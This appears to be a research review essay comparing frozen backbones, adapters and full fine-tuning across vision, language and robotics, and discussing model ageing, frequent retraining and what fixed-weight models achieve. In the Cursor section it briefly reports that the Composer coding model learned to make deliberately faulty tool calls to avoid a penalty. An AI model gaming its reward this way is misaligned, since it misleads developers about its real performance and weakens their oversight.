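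A transformer divides an image into small square patches. LoRA makes the same kind of change to every patch separately, whereas SIGMA also combines each patch with its neighbours, which helps to locate the edges of objects. This is why SIGMA did better than LoRA with fewer weights. Without the part that combines patches, SIGMA's detection score fell to 52.2, the same as LoRA's. Making the adapter five times larger did not help. How much an adapter recovers therefore depends on whether it can make the kind of change the task needs.

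Much larger backbones can match fine-tuned systems while frozen. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) froze a backbone with about 7 billion weights and trained a detector with 100 million weights on top. The combined system scored 66.1 on the same detection test, while the best fine-tuned rival scored 66.0. On a harder version of the test, with images that look different from the training data, it led 66.4 to 64.0. In segmentation, the frozen backbone scored 63.0, level with the best fine-tuned system.

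These results don't show that freezing leaves performance unharmed, because the competing systems used other backbones. One of them came within 0.2 points in detection with a backbone of only 300 million weights. Siméoni and colleagues may have made up for any loss in performance from freezing by using a larger backbone. Theirs has 7 billion weights and needs about 20 times as much computation per image as the 300-million-weight version in the same family. They point out that a single pass through a frozen backbone can serve several tasks, but a pass through theirs would have to serve about 20 before it took less computation than running a separate fine-tuned 300-million-weight backbone for each task. For a system that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, they followed the usual procedure and fine-tuned the backbone.

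The choice of head also affects the results. In *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested frozen backbones with the simplest possible head, a single layer that takes weighted sums of the features. With this head, the large DINOv3 backbone scored 55.9 in segmentation. It reached 63.0 in Siméoni and colleagues' system, which had 927 million trained weights around the backbone, extra training data and larger images. A developer can therefore keep a backbone frozen and still train almost a billion new weights in the rest of the system.

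A simple head can also make frozen features look worse than they are. In Fu and colleagues' segmentation test, a version of DINOv2 with about a billion weights scored 49.5, while a version of SigLIP 2, a backbone trained to match images to captions, scored 42.7. Xiong and colleagues used smaller versions of both with a more elaborate head, and the backbones scored almost the same, 51.6 and 51.7. SigLIP 2's features probably contained most of the information they seemed to lack, but in a form that a single layer could not use.

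What the features contain depends on what the backbone had to learn. Fu and colleagues trained two versions of a network on the same images and required one to reconstruct object edges hidden from it. With the backbone frozen, this raised accuracy in depth estimation from 81.4% to 84.4%, while accuracy in naming objects barely changed. Their full-size model, LingBot-Vision, has about 1.1 billion weights and learned from a tenth as many images as DINOv3. When frozen, it estimated indoor depth more accurately than the 7-billion-weight DINOv3 and came within 2.4 points of it in segmentation. Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, also aim for better features, but by training a backbone of 412 million weights to imitate three others with different strengths, including DINOv3. If frozen features keep improving at this rate, developers will be able to make up for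 freezing with a smaller increase in model size.

However, more pretraining can make some of a backbone's features worse. Siméoni and colleagues found that in long training runs, large backbones got better at recognising whole images, but their features for individual patches deteriorated. They had to add a separate training stage to repair this. A backbone that names objects well can therefore be a poor choice to freeze for a task that depends on exact positions.

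### Images unlike the training data

Freezing can hurt performance much more when the new images differ from those the backbone learned from. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) compares frozen and fully fine-tuned versions of one small network. Before the tests, the network had learned either to imitate DINOv3 or to name the objects in ImageNet, an older collection of labelled photographs.

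| Images | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, fine-tuned | ImageNet, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 62.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 63.0 |
| Rubber rings | 72.3 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Aerial photographs | 70.4 | 84.5 | 72.9 | 82.9 |
| X-rays of castings | 7.9 | 27.8 | 21.3 | 29.7 |

With DINOv3's features, freezing lowered the score by 1.6 points on steel and 20 points on X-rays. A likely reason for the gap is that the steel images are ordinary photographs, whereas X-rays show overlapping shadows unlike anything in the backbone's training data. Some of the gap may also come from differences in the tasks and the systems used. On steel and rubber, the system had to label pixels and used a large head, while on the aerial and X-ray images it had to find individual objects and used an older design.

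The choice of backbone mattered nearly as much on the X-rays as the choice to freeze. A frozen ImageNet backbone scored 21.3, so a developer who tried both backbones would have scored only 8.4 points below the best fine-tuned network. The experiment used a single random seed, and the rubber rings test had only 39 images, so gaps of a point or two mean little, but the aerial and X-ray gaps are much too large to dismiss for that reason.

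A model pretrained on a broad range of images may do better on a new task than one pretrained on a narrow range closer to that task. *DINO Soars* (2026), a study of satellite images, notes that DINOv3's developers also pretrained a version on satellite images, and that it did worse on a satellite benchmark than the version pretrained on ordinary images.

Other tests in unusual settings agree with the X-ray results but are harder to interpret. *DinoDental* (2026) calls adapting DINOv3's frozen features "crucial" for finding disease in panoramic dental X-rays. *DINOv3 Visual Representations for Blueberry Perception Toward Robotic Harvesting* (2026) reports that a frozen DINOv3 almost completely failed to detect clusters of blueberries, and that larger versions hardly did better. Fine-tuning might not have helped either, because the berries were small and crowded and the boxes people drew around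 clusters may not suit a detector.

### When full fine-tuning does harm

Full fine-tuning can also make a system worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared it with training only the last layer on ten image classification datasets. Full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like those in the training data (85% compared with 83%), but less accurate on images that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs (59% compared with 66%).

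Suppose, for example, that the right answer is always y = x₁ + x₂. A pretrained backbone computes a single feature, z = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the head multiplies z by a number v. By chance, x₂ is zero in every training example.

If the backbone stays frozen, training finds v = 2. The system then computes x₁ + x₂, which is correct everywhere, even though x₂ didn't matter in any training example.

If training can change the backbone too, and v starts at 1, then v and the weight on x₁ both rise until their product is 1. The weight on x₂ stays at 0.5, because no training example gives a reason to change it. With small training steps, v ends at about 1.2, and the system computes

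y ≈ x₁ + 0.6x₂

It is right on every training example and wrong as soon as x₂ is not zero. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. In general, when the backbone is a matrix B, each training example x moves it in proportion to

(y − vBx) v xᵀ

Training has no effect in any direction that the training examples do not cover. It changes the features for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones, and the head fits only the features that changed. Stopping the training early does not fix this mismatch.

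Kumar and colleagues addressed this problem by training the head first with the backbone frozen and then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first stage already finds v = 2, so the second stage doesn't distort the pretrained features. On the ten datasets, this method did 1 point better than ordinary full fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points better on unfamiliar ones, and it beat the frozen backbone on both. Freezing's advantage over ordinary full fine-tuning also disappeared when the pretrained features were weak or the new images were not very different.

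Freezing also helped in *LiT*, where Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) combined an image network with a text network. Each network turns its input into a vector, and training makes the vectors similar when a caption belongs to an image and dissimilar otherwise. The system can then classify images without labelled examples by finding the category description closest to each image. Zhai and colleagues found that this worked best when they started from a pretrained image network, froze it and trained only the text network. Their system reached 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 82.5% on ObjectNet, a deliberately difficult set of photographs.

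The text network learns to describe distinctions that the image network already makes. If the image network could change too, it would probably lose some of those distinctions, since captions mention only a small part of what is in a picture. Developers still freeze the image network. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), the text versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep it fixed to preserve its information about where things are.

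A shortage of training data makes full fine-tuning riskier. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026) tests ways of finding the altered parts of doctored images and scores them from 0 to 1. With a small training set, the largest model scored 0.774 with LoRA and 0.681 after full fine-tuning. Two smaller models scored 0.221 and 0.110 after full fine-tuning, well below the 0.530 of the best earlier method. Their training was unstable, so better settings might have prevented such low scores. But LoRA also did better at every model size with over ten times as much data.

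Changing part of the backbone can work better than freezing or changing all of it. *ViCo3D* (2026) describes a system that detects objects in shared laser scans, using DINOv2 as a source of extra information beside its main detector. Adapting the top 4 DINOv2 layers worked better than freezing all of them, but adapting 12 made the results much worse. The suggested reason is too little data to retrain so much of the network. The top layers also hold the most abstract information, which the new task was most likely to need in a different form.

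### How much an adapter can hold

In the vision experiments, LoRA usually recovered only part of the performance lost to freezing, but with language models it often recovers all of it. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the most careful comparison. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with adapters of many sizes and with full fine-tuning, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. On small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and reached the same final performance.

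This held only when the adapter covered all the layers, especially those that contain most of the weights. LoRA did worse when it covered only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, even with the same number of trainable weights. It also needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning did, and its performance dropped more when each training step averaged over many examples. A developer who reuses the settings for full fine-tuning could easily conclude that LoRA is worse. Xiong and colleagues put LoRA only in the attention layers, so their comparison may underrate it.

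The adapter must also be large enough for what it has to learn. Thinking Machines cites an estimate that a network can store about 2 bits per weight. Memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token, because a language model can already predict most of it. The smallest adapter for a Llama model with 8 billion weights has an inner dimension of 1 and about 3 million weights, so it could store about 6 million bits. One with an inner dimension of 256 has 700 million weights and could store about 1.4 billion bits.

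These figures allow a rough check on the proposals for company assistants. The agent in *Prosaic Continual Learning* writes 10,000 tokens of memories a day, or 3.65 million a year. Even the smallest adapter could in principle hold a year of these memories. But neither it nor the adapter with 700 million weights could hold the tens of billions of tokens that a developer might use to teach a model a new field. The estimate is of what a network can store after very long training, so it does not show how quickly an adapter would learn or how reliably the model would recall a particular fact.

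When an adapter runs out of capacity, its learning gradually falls behind full fine-tuning rather than stopping suddenly, and smaller adapters fall behind sooner. Thinking Machines accepts earlier evidence that LoRA does worse when training resembles pretraining, which uses enormous amounts of text.

Reinforcement learning needs far less room. In the kind that Thinking Machines tested, the model writes a whole answer and learns only whether it was right, which is about one bit. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each therefore supplies at most

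10,000 × 32 = 320,000 bits

This is about a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest LoRA adapter, which still matched full fine-tuning. An assistant that learns mainly from whether users accept its suggestions would be in a similar position.

LoRA is also cheaper to train. For a weight matrix with N rows and N columns, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the error back to earlier layers and N² to work out how to change the weights. LoRA replaces the last step with a much smaller calculation, so the total is

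2N² + 6NR

where R is the inner dimension. When R is small compared with N, this is about two thirds of the cost of full fine-tuning. The first two steps remain because the error still has to pass through the frozen weights to reach the adapters below.

Later tests support the main result, though mostly on a small scale. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning when data was limited. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the experiments with Hugging Face's software. kalomaze's *RL Learning with LoRA* reports further experiments and agrees that the main constraint is how much information each example carries. On Skianis and Likas's six small tasks, LoRA averaged slightly higher than full fine-tuning, which fits the same pattern.

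The main measure in Thinking Machines' supervised experiments was how well the model predicted text like its training data. Two models can score equally on this measure but differ in what they have forgotten or how they handle unfamiliar requests. Kumar and colleagues' results show the risk of relying on performance on familiar data, since the systems that scored 2 points higher on familiar images scored 7 points lower on unfamiliar ones.

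### Systems built from separately trained parts

So far, the frozen part has been a backbone with a new head on top. Larger systems join several trained parts, and developers can train them separately or together. Suppose that in a self-driving car, a detector with weights B produces a description z of the road, and a planner uses z to choose a path. If L is the error in the path, training both together changes the detector according to

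∂L/∂B = (∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂B)

The first factor measures how much each part of the description matters for driving. With joint training, the detector can learn that missing a child at the kerb is much worse than missing a parked car two streets away. A separately trained detector never receives this information, so its developers have to decide in advance which mistakes matter most, and the planner has to handle the errors that remain. How much this worsens the driving depends on how well the developers choose. *ViCo3D* covers only the detector, so it does not measure this effect.

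Developers can similarly join a frozen language model to a vision network by training a small connecting network, which turns image features into vectors that the language model processes like tokens. This resembles the Cartridges method in the Berkeley study, which also gave a frozen model trained numbers in place of text. The language model keeps its abilities with text, but it can use only the image information that the connector passes on. If the connector drops the small print on a label, the language model cannot recover it by reasoning.

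*FlexOlmo* (2025) takes separation further. It starts from a public language model with 7 billion weights that trained on a trillion tokens. Each owner of a private dataset takes a copy and trains it on another 50 billion tokens of their own data. The developers then combine the results into one model with 37 billion weights. For each token, a small network called a router chooses four of the eight expert modules and mixes their outputs:

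output = w₁E₁(x) + w₂E₂(x) + w₃E₃(x) + w₄E₄(x)

The experts trained on 400 billion tokens in total, while the optional router training used only 5 billion, so almost all the learning happens before the experts are combined. Starting from the same public model helps because it gives the experts similar internal features.

The right test of whether separate training reduces performance is to compare the combined model with a model of the same size trained on all the datasets together, using the same amount of computing. An improvement over the public model, which averages 42.4 on 31 tasks, would not by itself settle the question, because the combined model has five times as many weights and was trained on much more text. Separate training should reduce performance most on questions that need knowledge from two datasets at once, since the router can mix the experts' outputs but cannot train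 one expert on another's data.

The clearest evidence against freezing comes from robotics. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the company Physical Intelligence studied robots whose backbone had learned from images and text. A second module, the action expert, uses the backbone's features to control the robot's movements. When the researchers froze the backbone, the robot performed badly. This is unsurprising, because a model can describe a photograph of a cup without representing the exact angle at which a gripper should approach it.

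Training everything together caused a different problem. The action expert starts from random weights, so at first its errors change the backbone in ways that have little to do with language. In a table-clearing test, an earlier model with this kind of design struggled to follow instructions. Another model, which produced its movements as tokens, followed instructions well but took twice as long to finish.

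The solution was to let the action expert use the backbone's features while blocking its errors from changing them. In the formula for the car, this sets ∂L/∂B to zero for the action expert's errors. The backbone is not frozen, because it still learns from other material, including images with text. The resulting robot followed instructions well and learned as quickly as the slower model. The experiment suggests that it is easy to confuse whether a part may change at all with which other parts may change it. A developer who only wants to protect a backbone's abilities may not need to freeze it.

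### What predicts the loss

The table gives the drop in score from freezing, calculated as the score after full fine-tuning minus the score with the frozen part, in points out of 100. The studies use different measures, so small differences between rows are not meaningful.

| Domain | What stayed frozen | Cost of freezing | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects in everyday photographs | The whole backbone | 5.1 | DINOv2, 86 million weights |
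| The same | The backbone's original weights, with the SIGMA adapter | 1.3 | The adapter's own designers ran the test |
| Labelling defects on steel | The whole backbone | 1.6 | Large head, ordinary photographs |
| Finding objects in aerial photographs | The whole backbone | 14.1 | Unusual viewpoint, older type of detector |
| Finding defects in X-rays | The whole backbone | 20.0 | 8.4 with the best choice of backbone |
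| Naming objects in familiar images | Everything except the last layer | 2 | Average of ten datasets |
| Naming objects in unfamiliar images | Everything except the last layer | −7 | Good features and a large shift; careful fine-tuning removes the advantage |
| Finding altered parts of images | The backbone's original weights, with LoRA | −9.3 | Little training data |
| Language, small and medium datasets | The model's original weights, with LoRA | About 0 | Adapter in all layers, well-chosen learning rate |
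| Language, very large datasets | The model's original weights, with LoRA | Grows with the amount of data | Adapter runs out of room |
| Robot control | The whole backbone | Large | Backbone learned from images and text |

Freezing is most likely to cause only a small loss when the frozen features already contain what the new task needs. This is more likely when pretraining was broad or the new task resembles the old one. Steel defects are new to a backbone trained on photographs, but it has already learned to detect the edges and textures that help identify them. Tasks involving X-rays or robot movements depend on distinctions that training on photographs did not require.

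The effect of freezing depends partly on the amount of new data. When data is scarce, full fine-tuning can do more harm than good, as it did with the doctored images. But freezing can also hurt performance when data is scarce. On the X-rays, with only 706 training images, freezing DINOv3's features lowered performance by 20 points. Billions of tokens contain much more to learn than an adapter can store. Between these extremes, a well-designed adapter usually recovers most of the performance lost by freezing.

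These patterns suggest a low-compute test for a developer deciding what to freeze. The developer trains a simple head on the frozen backbone, then a larger head, then an adapter, and stops when the score no longer improves much. If the larger head closes the gap, the features already contained the information. If only the adapter does, the backbone needs to change. The developer should also run the test on unusual inputs, because the methods' ranking can reverse there.

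Most of these studies froze parts to save computing or preserve useful features, rather than to make the parts testable. Siméoni and colleagues wanted one backbone to serve many tasks, Zhai and colleagues wanted to keep a good image network, and *FlexOlmo* was designed for data that its owners could not share. In nearly all of them, the frozen part was the one that perceives or reads, while the part that makes decisions was new and trainable. Someone who freezes a component for testing might instead choose the part that makes decisions, and might have to keep it fixed for years while the rest of the system changes. The effects of freezing it could be quite different from any in the table.

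## Records from systems in use

AI products stay in use much longer than most experiments on frozen parts last, so what a developer loses by freezing a part also depends on how quickly it goes out of date and what rivals do in the meantime. Researchers have tested fixed models on later and later data to see how they age. Companies that retrain every few days or hours have published some of their results. A growing public record also shows what general models such as Claude and GPT can do with weights fixed before release. In nearly all of these cases, continual learning means updating weights, usually in batches.

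### Prediction models that go out of date

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that models got worse with age in 91% of the cases they tested. The study predates ChatGPT and did not include language models, so the figure does not describe AI in general. It paired each of four standard kinds of prediction model (a linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) with each of 32 sets of records, for 128 pairs. The models predicted the next day's temperature or humidity in Basel, patients' waiting times at four hospital clinics, flight delays at 15 American airports, or the next day's closing prices of 11 shares.

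The researchers did not follow any system in use. They simulated use with old records by picking a date at random, training a model on the year before it, and testing the frozen model on records from some time later. They did this 20,000 times and measured ageing as

relative error = squared error at the later date ÷ squared error at release

A value of 1 means the model predicts as well as it did on its first day, and 2 means its error has doubled. The study used only models that predicted well at first and only records without gaps or sudden jumps, so the failures did not require a dramatic event.

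The 91% covers different kinds of ageing. Some models got slowly worse, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one set of records, the neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, but the linear model stayed accurate for several years. In other cases the typical error hardly changed while the worst errors grew. Vela and colleagues don't say how much worse a model had to get to be counted, so the 91% may include declines too small for a user to notice.

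The choice of model can matter as much as its age. A random forest, for example, predicts by averaging outcomes from its training data. If a share traded between $50 and $80 during the training year, the forest cannot predict a price above $80, and its error will grow as the price rises past that level. A linear model can follow the same upward trend without retraining. Vela and colleagues conclude that developers should look for the causes of ageing in the models as well as in the data.

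Some of the ageing also came from too little training data. Many models' errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, and the cycle was stronger in models trained on three months of weather instead of a full year. Such a model gets worse in summer and better again the next winter, although nobody has changed it.

The study does not show how much retraining would have helped, because it compares each model's later performance with its performance at release, not with that of a model newly trained at the later date. Suppose a model's error is 10 at release and 15 two years later. If flights have become harder for any model to predict, a newly trained one might have an error of 14, so retraining would remove only a fifth of the increase. Picking the dates at random reduces this problem but does not remove it.

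*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) has the opposite limitation, since it compares ways of updating but provides little evidence about freezing. It uses five years of maintenance data from Bosch, covering 25 product configurations that came into production at different times. A model that predicts when machines need maintenance has to learn each new configuration without getting worse on the older ones, which are still running. Bosch's machines produce so much sensor data that keeping all of it and retraining from scratch is often impractical.

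Methods designed to prevent forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning, learning from each new example as it arrived, and training a separate model for each configuration. Almost all of these alternatives also update the weights. The separate models come closest to freezing, since a developer can stop updating each one once its configuration is established. The result is good evidence that a manufacturer that updates its model should guard against forgetting. But it doesn't show what Bosch would lose by using a single frozen model, and the savings come from tests on historical data, not from a factory's accounts.

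Hospitals have a similar problem, because patients, equipment and the way doctors write all change. *Impression-regularized finetuning enables small language models to extract cervical spine fractures* trained small language models on radiology reports from 2017 and tested them on reports from 2018 to 2022. The later reports differed in length, vocabulary, patients' ages and how many of them described a fracture. The tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported fractures that were real (P) with the share of real fractures that the model found (R):

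F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

With ordinary LoRA training, a model with 1 billion weights averaged 0.615 over successive 90-day periods, and its score typically varied by about 0.1 between periods. Training the same model with a method that used the radiologist's summary in each report raised the average to 0.750 and reduced the variation. A model with 4 billion weights averaged 0.871 with ordinary training and 0.893 with the new method. Better training and a larger model therefore made the system more accurate and more stable over five years without updates.

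These scores can also change when the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model always finds 90% of fractures and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other reports. If 10% of reports describe a fracture, its F1 score is 0.87. If the share falls to 5%, false alarms make up more of its positive answers and the score drops to 0.79. A hospital that retrained its model because of that drop might gain nothing.

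### Which knowledge ages fastest

The most detailed evidence for language models comes from *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), which used 114 collections of web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl gathered between May 2013 and July 2024. A model with 3 billion weights first trained on 110 billion tokens from May 2013. It then trained on about 3 billion more tokens for each later collection in turn, as if its developers released a new version about once a month.

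After each update, the researchers tested the model on text from earlier, current and later months. They measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Comparing the model's perplexity on current and later text gives a rough idea of how fast different kinds of knowledge go out of date.

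| Kind of text | Rise in perplexity on later text |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, an AI programming library | 19% |
| Web pages in general | 17% |
| News sites | 11% |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 10% |
| Wikipedia, facts that changed | 5% |
| Wikipedia, facts that stayed the same | 3% |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older numerical library | About 0% |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | −2% |

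These are averages over gaps that range from a month to several years, so they are not yearly rates. The order makes sense because PyTorch, first released in 2016, has changed quickly, while NumPy goes back to 1995 and mathematics changes very little. A coding assistant such as CodeBot would need frequent updates for some libraries and hardly any for others.

The negative figure for mathematics is more surprising, because it means earlier versions of the model did better than later ones. The early web pages contained more of the relevant material, and the model gradually forgot it as it trained on newer pages. For mathematics, freezing the model would have been better than updating it this way.

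Mixing old pages into each month's training largely prevented the forgetting. The next table compares three ways of keeping a model current against training one from scratch on pages from the whole period. The middle method used equal parts new and old pages and gradually reduced the size of its updates.

| Method | Total training tokens | Perplexity on older months | On the current month | On later months |
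|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates with new pages only | 440 billion | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| Monthly updates with half old pages | 440 billion | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| A new model from scratch about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Monthly updates that included old pages did about as well on older text as retraining from scratch, and slightly better on current and later text. They used 2.6 times less computation. Part of the advantage on current text comes from the schedule, because a model that developers replace every two years is on average about a year old. A company that retrained from scratch every six months would narrow this gap but spend far more.

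No training method worked best for every subject. Old pages helped the model with mathematics and NumPy but made it worse at PyTorch and Stack Overflow, where much of the old material was out of date. On Wikipedia, the model often did best on a month's facts several years after training on that month's pages, probably because later pages repeated the same facts. So a model updated immediately may not learn a new fact as well as one updated after more people have written about it.

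General abilities depended little on how recent the training data was. On 22 standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, a model trained only on web pages from May 2013 scored 48.5. Eleven years of updates raised this to 50.1 at most, and training from scratch on the whole period reached 50.6. The tests mostly concern things that don't change, and larger models might gain more from newer data. But the difference is small enough to suggest that a frozen language model mainly falls behind on current information, which is also what documents in the context window can supply most easily. Li and colleagues did not let their models look anything up, so their results don't show how well retrieval would solve the problem.

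### Systems that companies retrain within hours

Advertising and recommendation are the clearest commercial cases for frequent updating. A prediction of whether somebody will click on an advertisement can be checked within minutes, without anyone labeling the data. New advertisements and videos also appear constantly, and a model that hasn't been trained on them has little basis for its predictions.

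In 2014 Facebook reported that its click predictions became steadily less accurate as its models aged. Its researchers had trained models on one day of data and tested them on each of the next six days. Training every day instead of every week reduced the prediction error by about 1%. Nobody would notice this in most products, but a company that sells billions of advertisements can earn a lot from it.

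In Facebook's system, a set of decision trees turned information about the user and the advertisement into features, and a simple linear model turned those features into a prediction. Training the trees took many hours, so the researchers proposed retraining them daily or every few days and leaving them frozen in between, while the linear model learned almost in real time.

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, described a faster system called Monolith in 2022. Monolith keeps a separate list of numbers for each user and each item it can recommend, and a shared neural network combines them. When somebody watches a video, training changes the numbers for that user and that video. ByteDance copied these changes to the live system every few minutes but updated the shared network only about once a day, because the network changed much more slowly. The frequent updates took few resources because most of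 the numbers did not change between one copy and the next.

On a public set of advertising data, ByteDance measured how often a model ranked a clicked advertisement above an unclicked one. A model that stopped learning after its initial training got about 79.4% of these comparisons right. With updates every five hours it got about 79.7%, and with updates every half hour about 79.8%, so most of the gain came from updating at all. In a live test on its own advertising, ByteDance reported improvements of between 14% and 18% over ordinary batch training. The underlying scores would be useful because these improvements are so much larger than the gain on public data, but the company published only the percentages.

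Cursor applies the same idea to programming. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while somebody types, and the company reported in September 2025 that it was retraining the model on users' reactions. Releasing a new version and collecting enough data for the next one took between one and a half and two hours. In Cursor's simplified example, the model earns 0.75 when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it and gets nothing if it stays silent. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

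0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should speak up only when the chance is above 25%.

Cursor said that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model mostly got better at judging when not to make a suggestion, which helps programmers who don't want constant interruptions but isn't the same as learning to write better code.

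Cursor later extended the method to Composer, the model behind its coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. It reported in 2026 that Composer's edits were about 2% more likely to remain in users' code and that users sent about 3% fewer dissatisfied replies. But for a time, Cursor discarded examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly, and Composer learned to make a faulty call when it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. A frozen model could not have learned this behavior from its users. Cursor changed the reward to correct it.

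All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and outsiders cannot check them. The companies have a strong incentive to measure correctly for their own purposes, and they can show two versions of a system to different users at the same time to see which does better. This can show that a new version is better. To show that the improvement depends on constant retraining, a company would also have to keep an older version running and measure how far it fell behind. Facebook's and ByteDance's tests did something like this, but Cursor's published results mainly compare one version with another. The Tab model might have kept most of its improvement if Cursor had frozen it after a few rounds.

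Even so, the recommendation companies have strong evidence that freezing a system for a week would cost them money. Few other products have such quick, plentiful feedback and such a simple measure of success. A law firm may not know for a year whether its AI assistant's advice was good, and by then it may be using a different model.

### Long tasks and fixed weights

General models have kept improving even though their developers fix the weights behind each version, which is evidence against predictions that fixed models would soon stall. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tracks this progress with a "time horizon", the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people with relevant skills take to do the task. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, cites a horizon of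 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. The change of tasks may explain part of the difference between 5 and 27 hours, but the horizon was only about an hour in March 2025.

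A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for 27 hours or that it is reliable on tasks of that length. METR's original method fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the horizon, and b determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% for any b. If b were 0.86, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person 5.4 hours and on 23% of those that take 108 hours.

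The main measure uses tasks whose success a program or a person can check. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

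Patel would expect this pattern, since he thinks models lack the judgement people build up on the job. METR's staff have spent years learning what makes a test useful, while a model has to work it out from its instructions. But the way models are trained could also explain the results. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so developers have had more success training models for mathematics and programming than for research taste. Giving a model extensive notes on METR's past tests, including the failures, would help distinguish these explanations.

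METR's comparison with people also leaves out much of the value of experience, because its human testers usually know the field but not the particular project. In 2025 METR found, on a small number of problems, that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the codebase. If that ratio held generally, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take an experienced insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours. So a frozen model can match a skilled newcomer on long tasks and still be much less useful than an employee who has worked on the project for two years. Time horizons don't measure how much of that difference notes can make up, because the model starts each task with no memory of the last one.

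### New proofs

Results in mathematics pose a stronger challenge to the idea that fixed models can't go beyond their training. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of results by an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Subhash Khot's conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find approximate answers even slightly better than those a standard method gives. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof comes with a version that the program Lean can check. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without help from an AI system.

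These results bear on Byrnes's argument that a frozen model cannot build up new ideas, if the weights stayed fixed while the model worked. The available descriptions suggest that they did. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model produced all the results, mostly from a single prompt, with an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution. That sounds like ordinary use of a fixed model, which reasons in its context window and then stops. But the model was unreleased, so outsiders can't check how it worked.

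Google DeepMind's AlphaProof updated its weights while working on problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It generated variations of a problem, tried to prove them and trained on its successes until it found a solution. A result from such a system is evidence for weight updating, even if the developers discard the new weights afterwards.

Results from models that were already on sale are easier to interpret. Aaronson's *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* reports that a May 2026 paper on electrical flows in graphs solved a longstanding open problem using a proof from GPT-5.5 Pro. In July, Anthropic's Levant Alpöge announced that Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about when polynomial functions can be reversed. Anthropic keeps the weights behind a model name fixed, so if Alpöge used the released model, its weights did not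 change as it worked.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model with fixed weights can only recombine familiar ideas in simple ways. They are weaker evidence against the narrower version of Byrnes's claim. The models had already learned a great deal of mathematics in training, so they did not have to build a whole field from its basic concepts, as a model that had never seen linear algebra would in his example. The construction in the Unique Games proof may be completely new, but the model could express it in concepts it had already learned.

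The results also don't show how much better a model would do if it learned from its own work. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of related results, or about one for every 11 problems. The single prompts suggest that it approached each problem separately. If so, it had to rediscover any useful trick from an earlier problem before using it again. A mathematician who had just solved several problems would expect the next one in the same area to be easier. Nobody has published a comparison in which the same model keeps what it learned from one problem to the next.

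### How often a new version arrives

The success of frozen models is weaker evidence about freezing than it seems, because their developers replace them so often. Anthropic and OpenAI released their main versions in 2026 as follows.

| Developer | Version | When it became available | Time since the version above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | April | |
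| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Late September | About 16 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 5 to 9 weeks |
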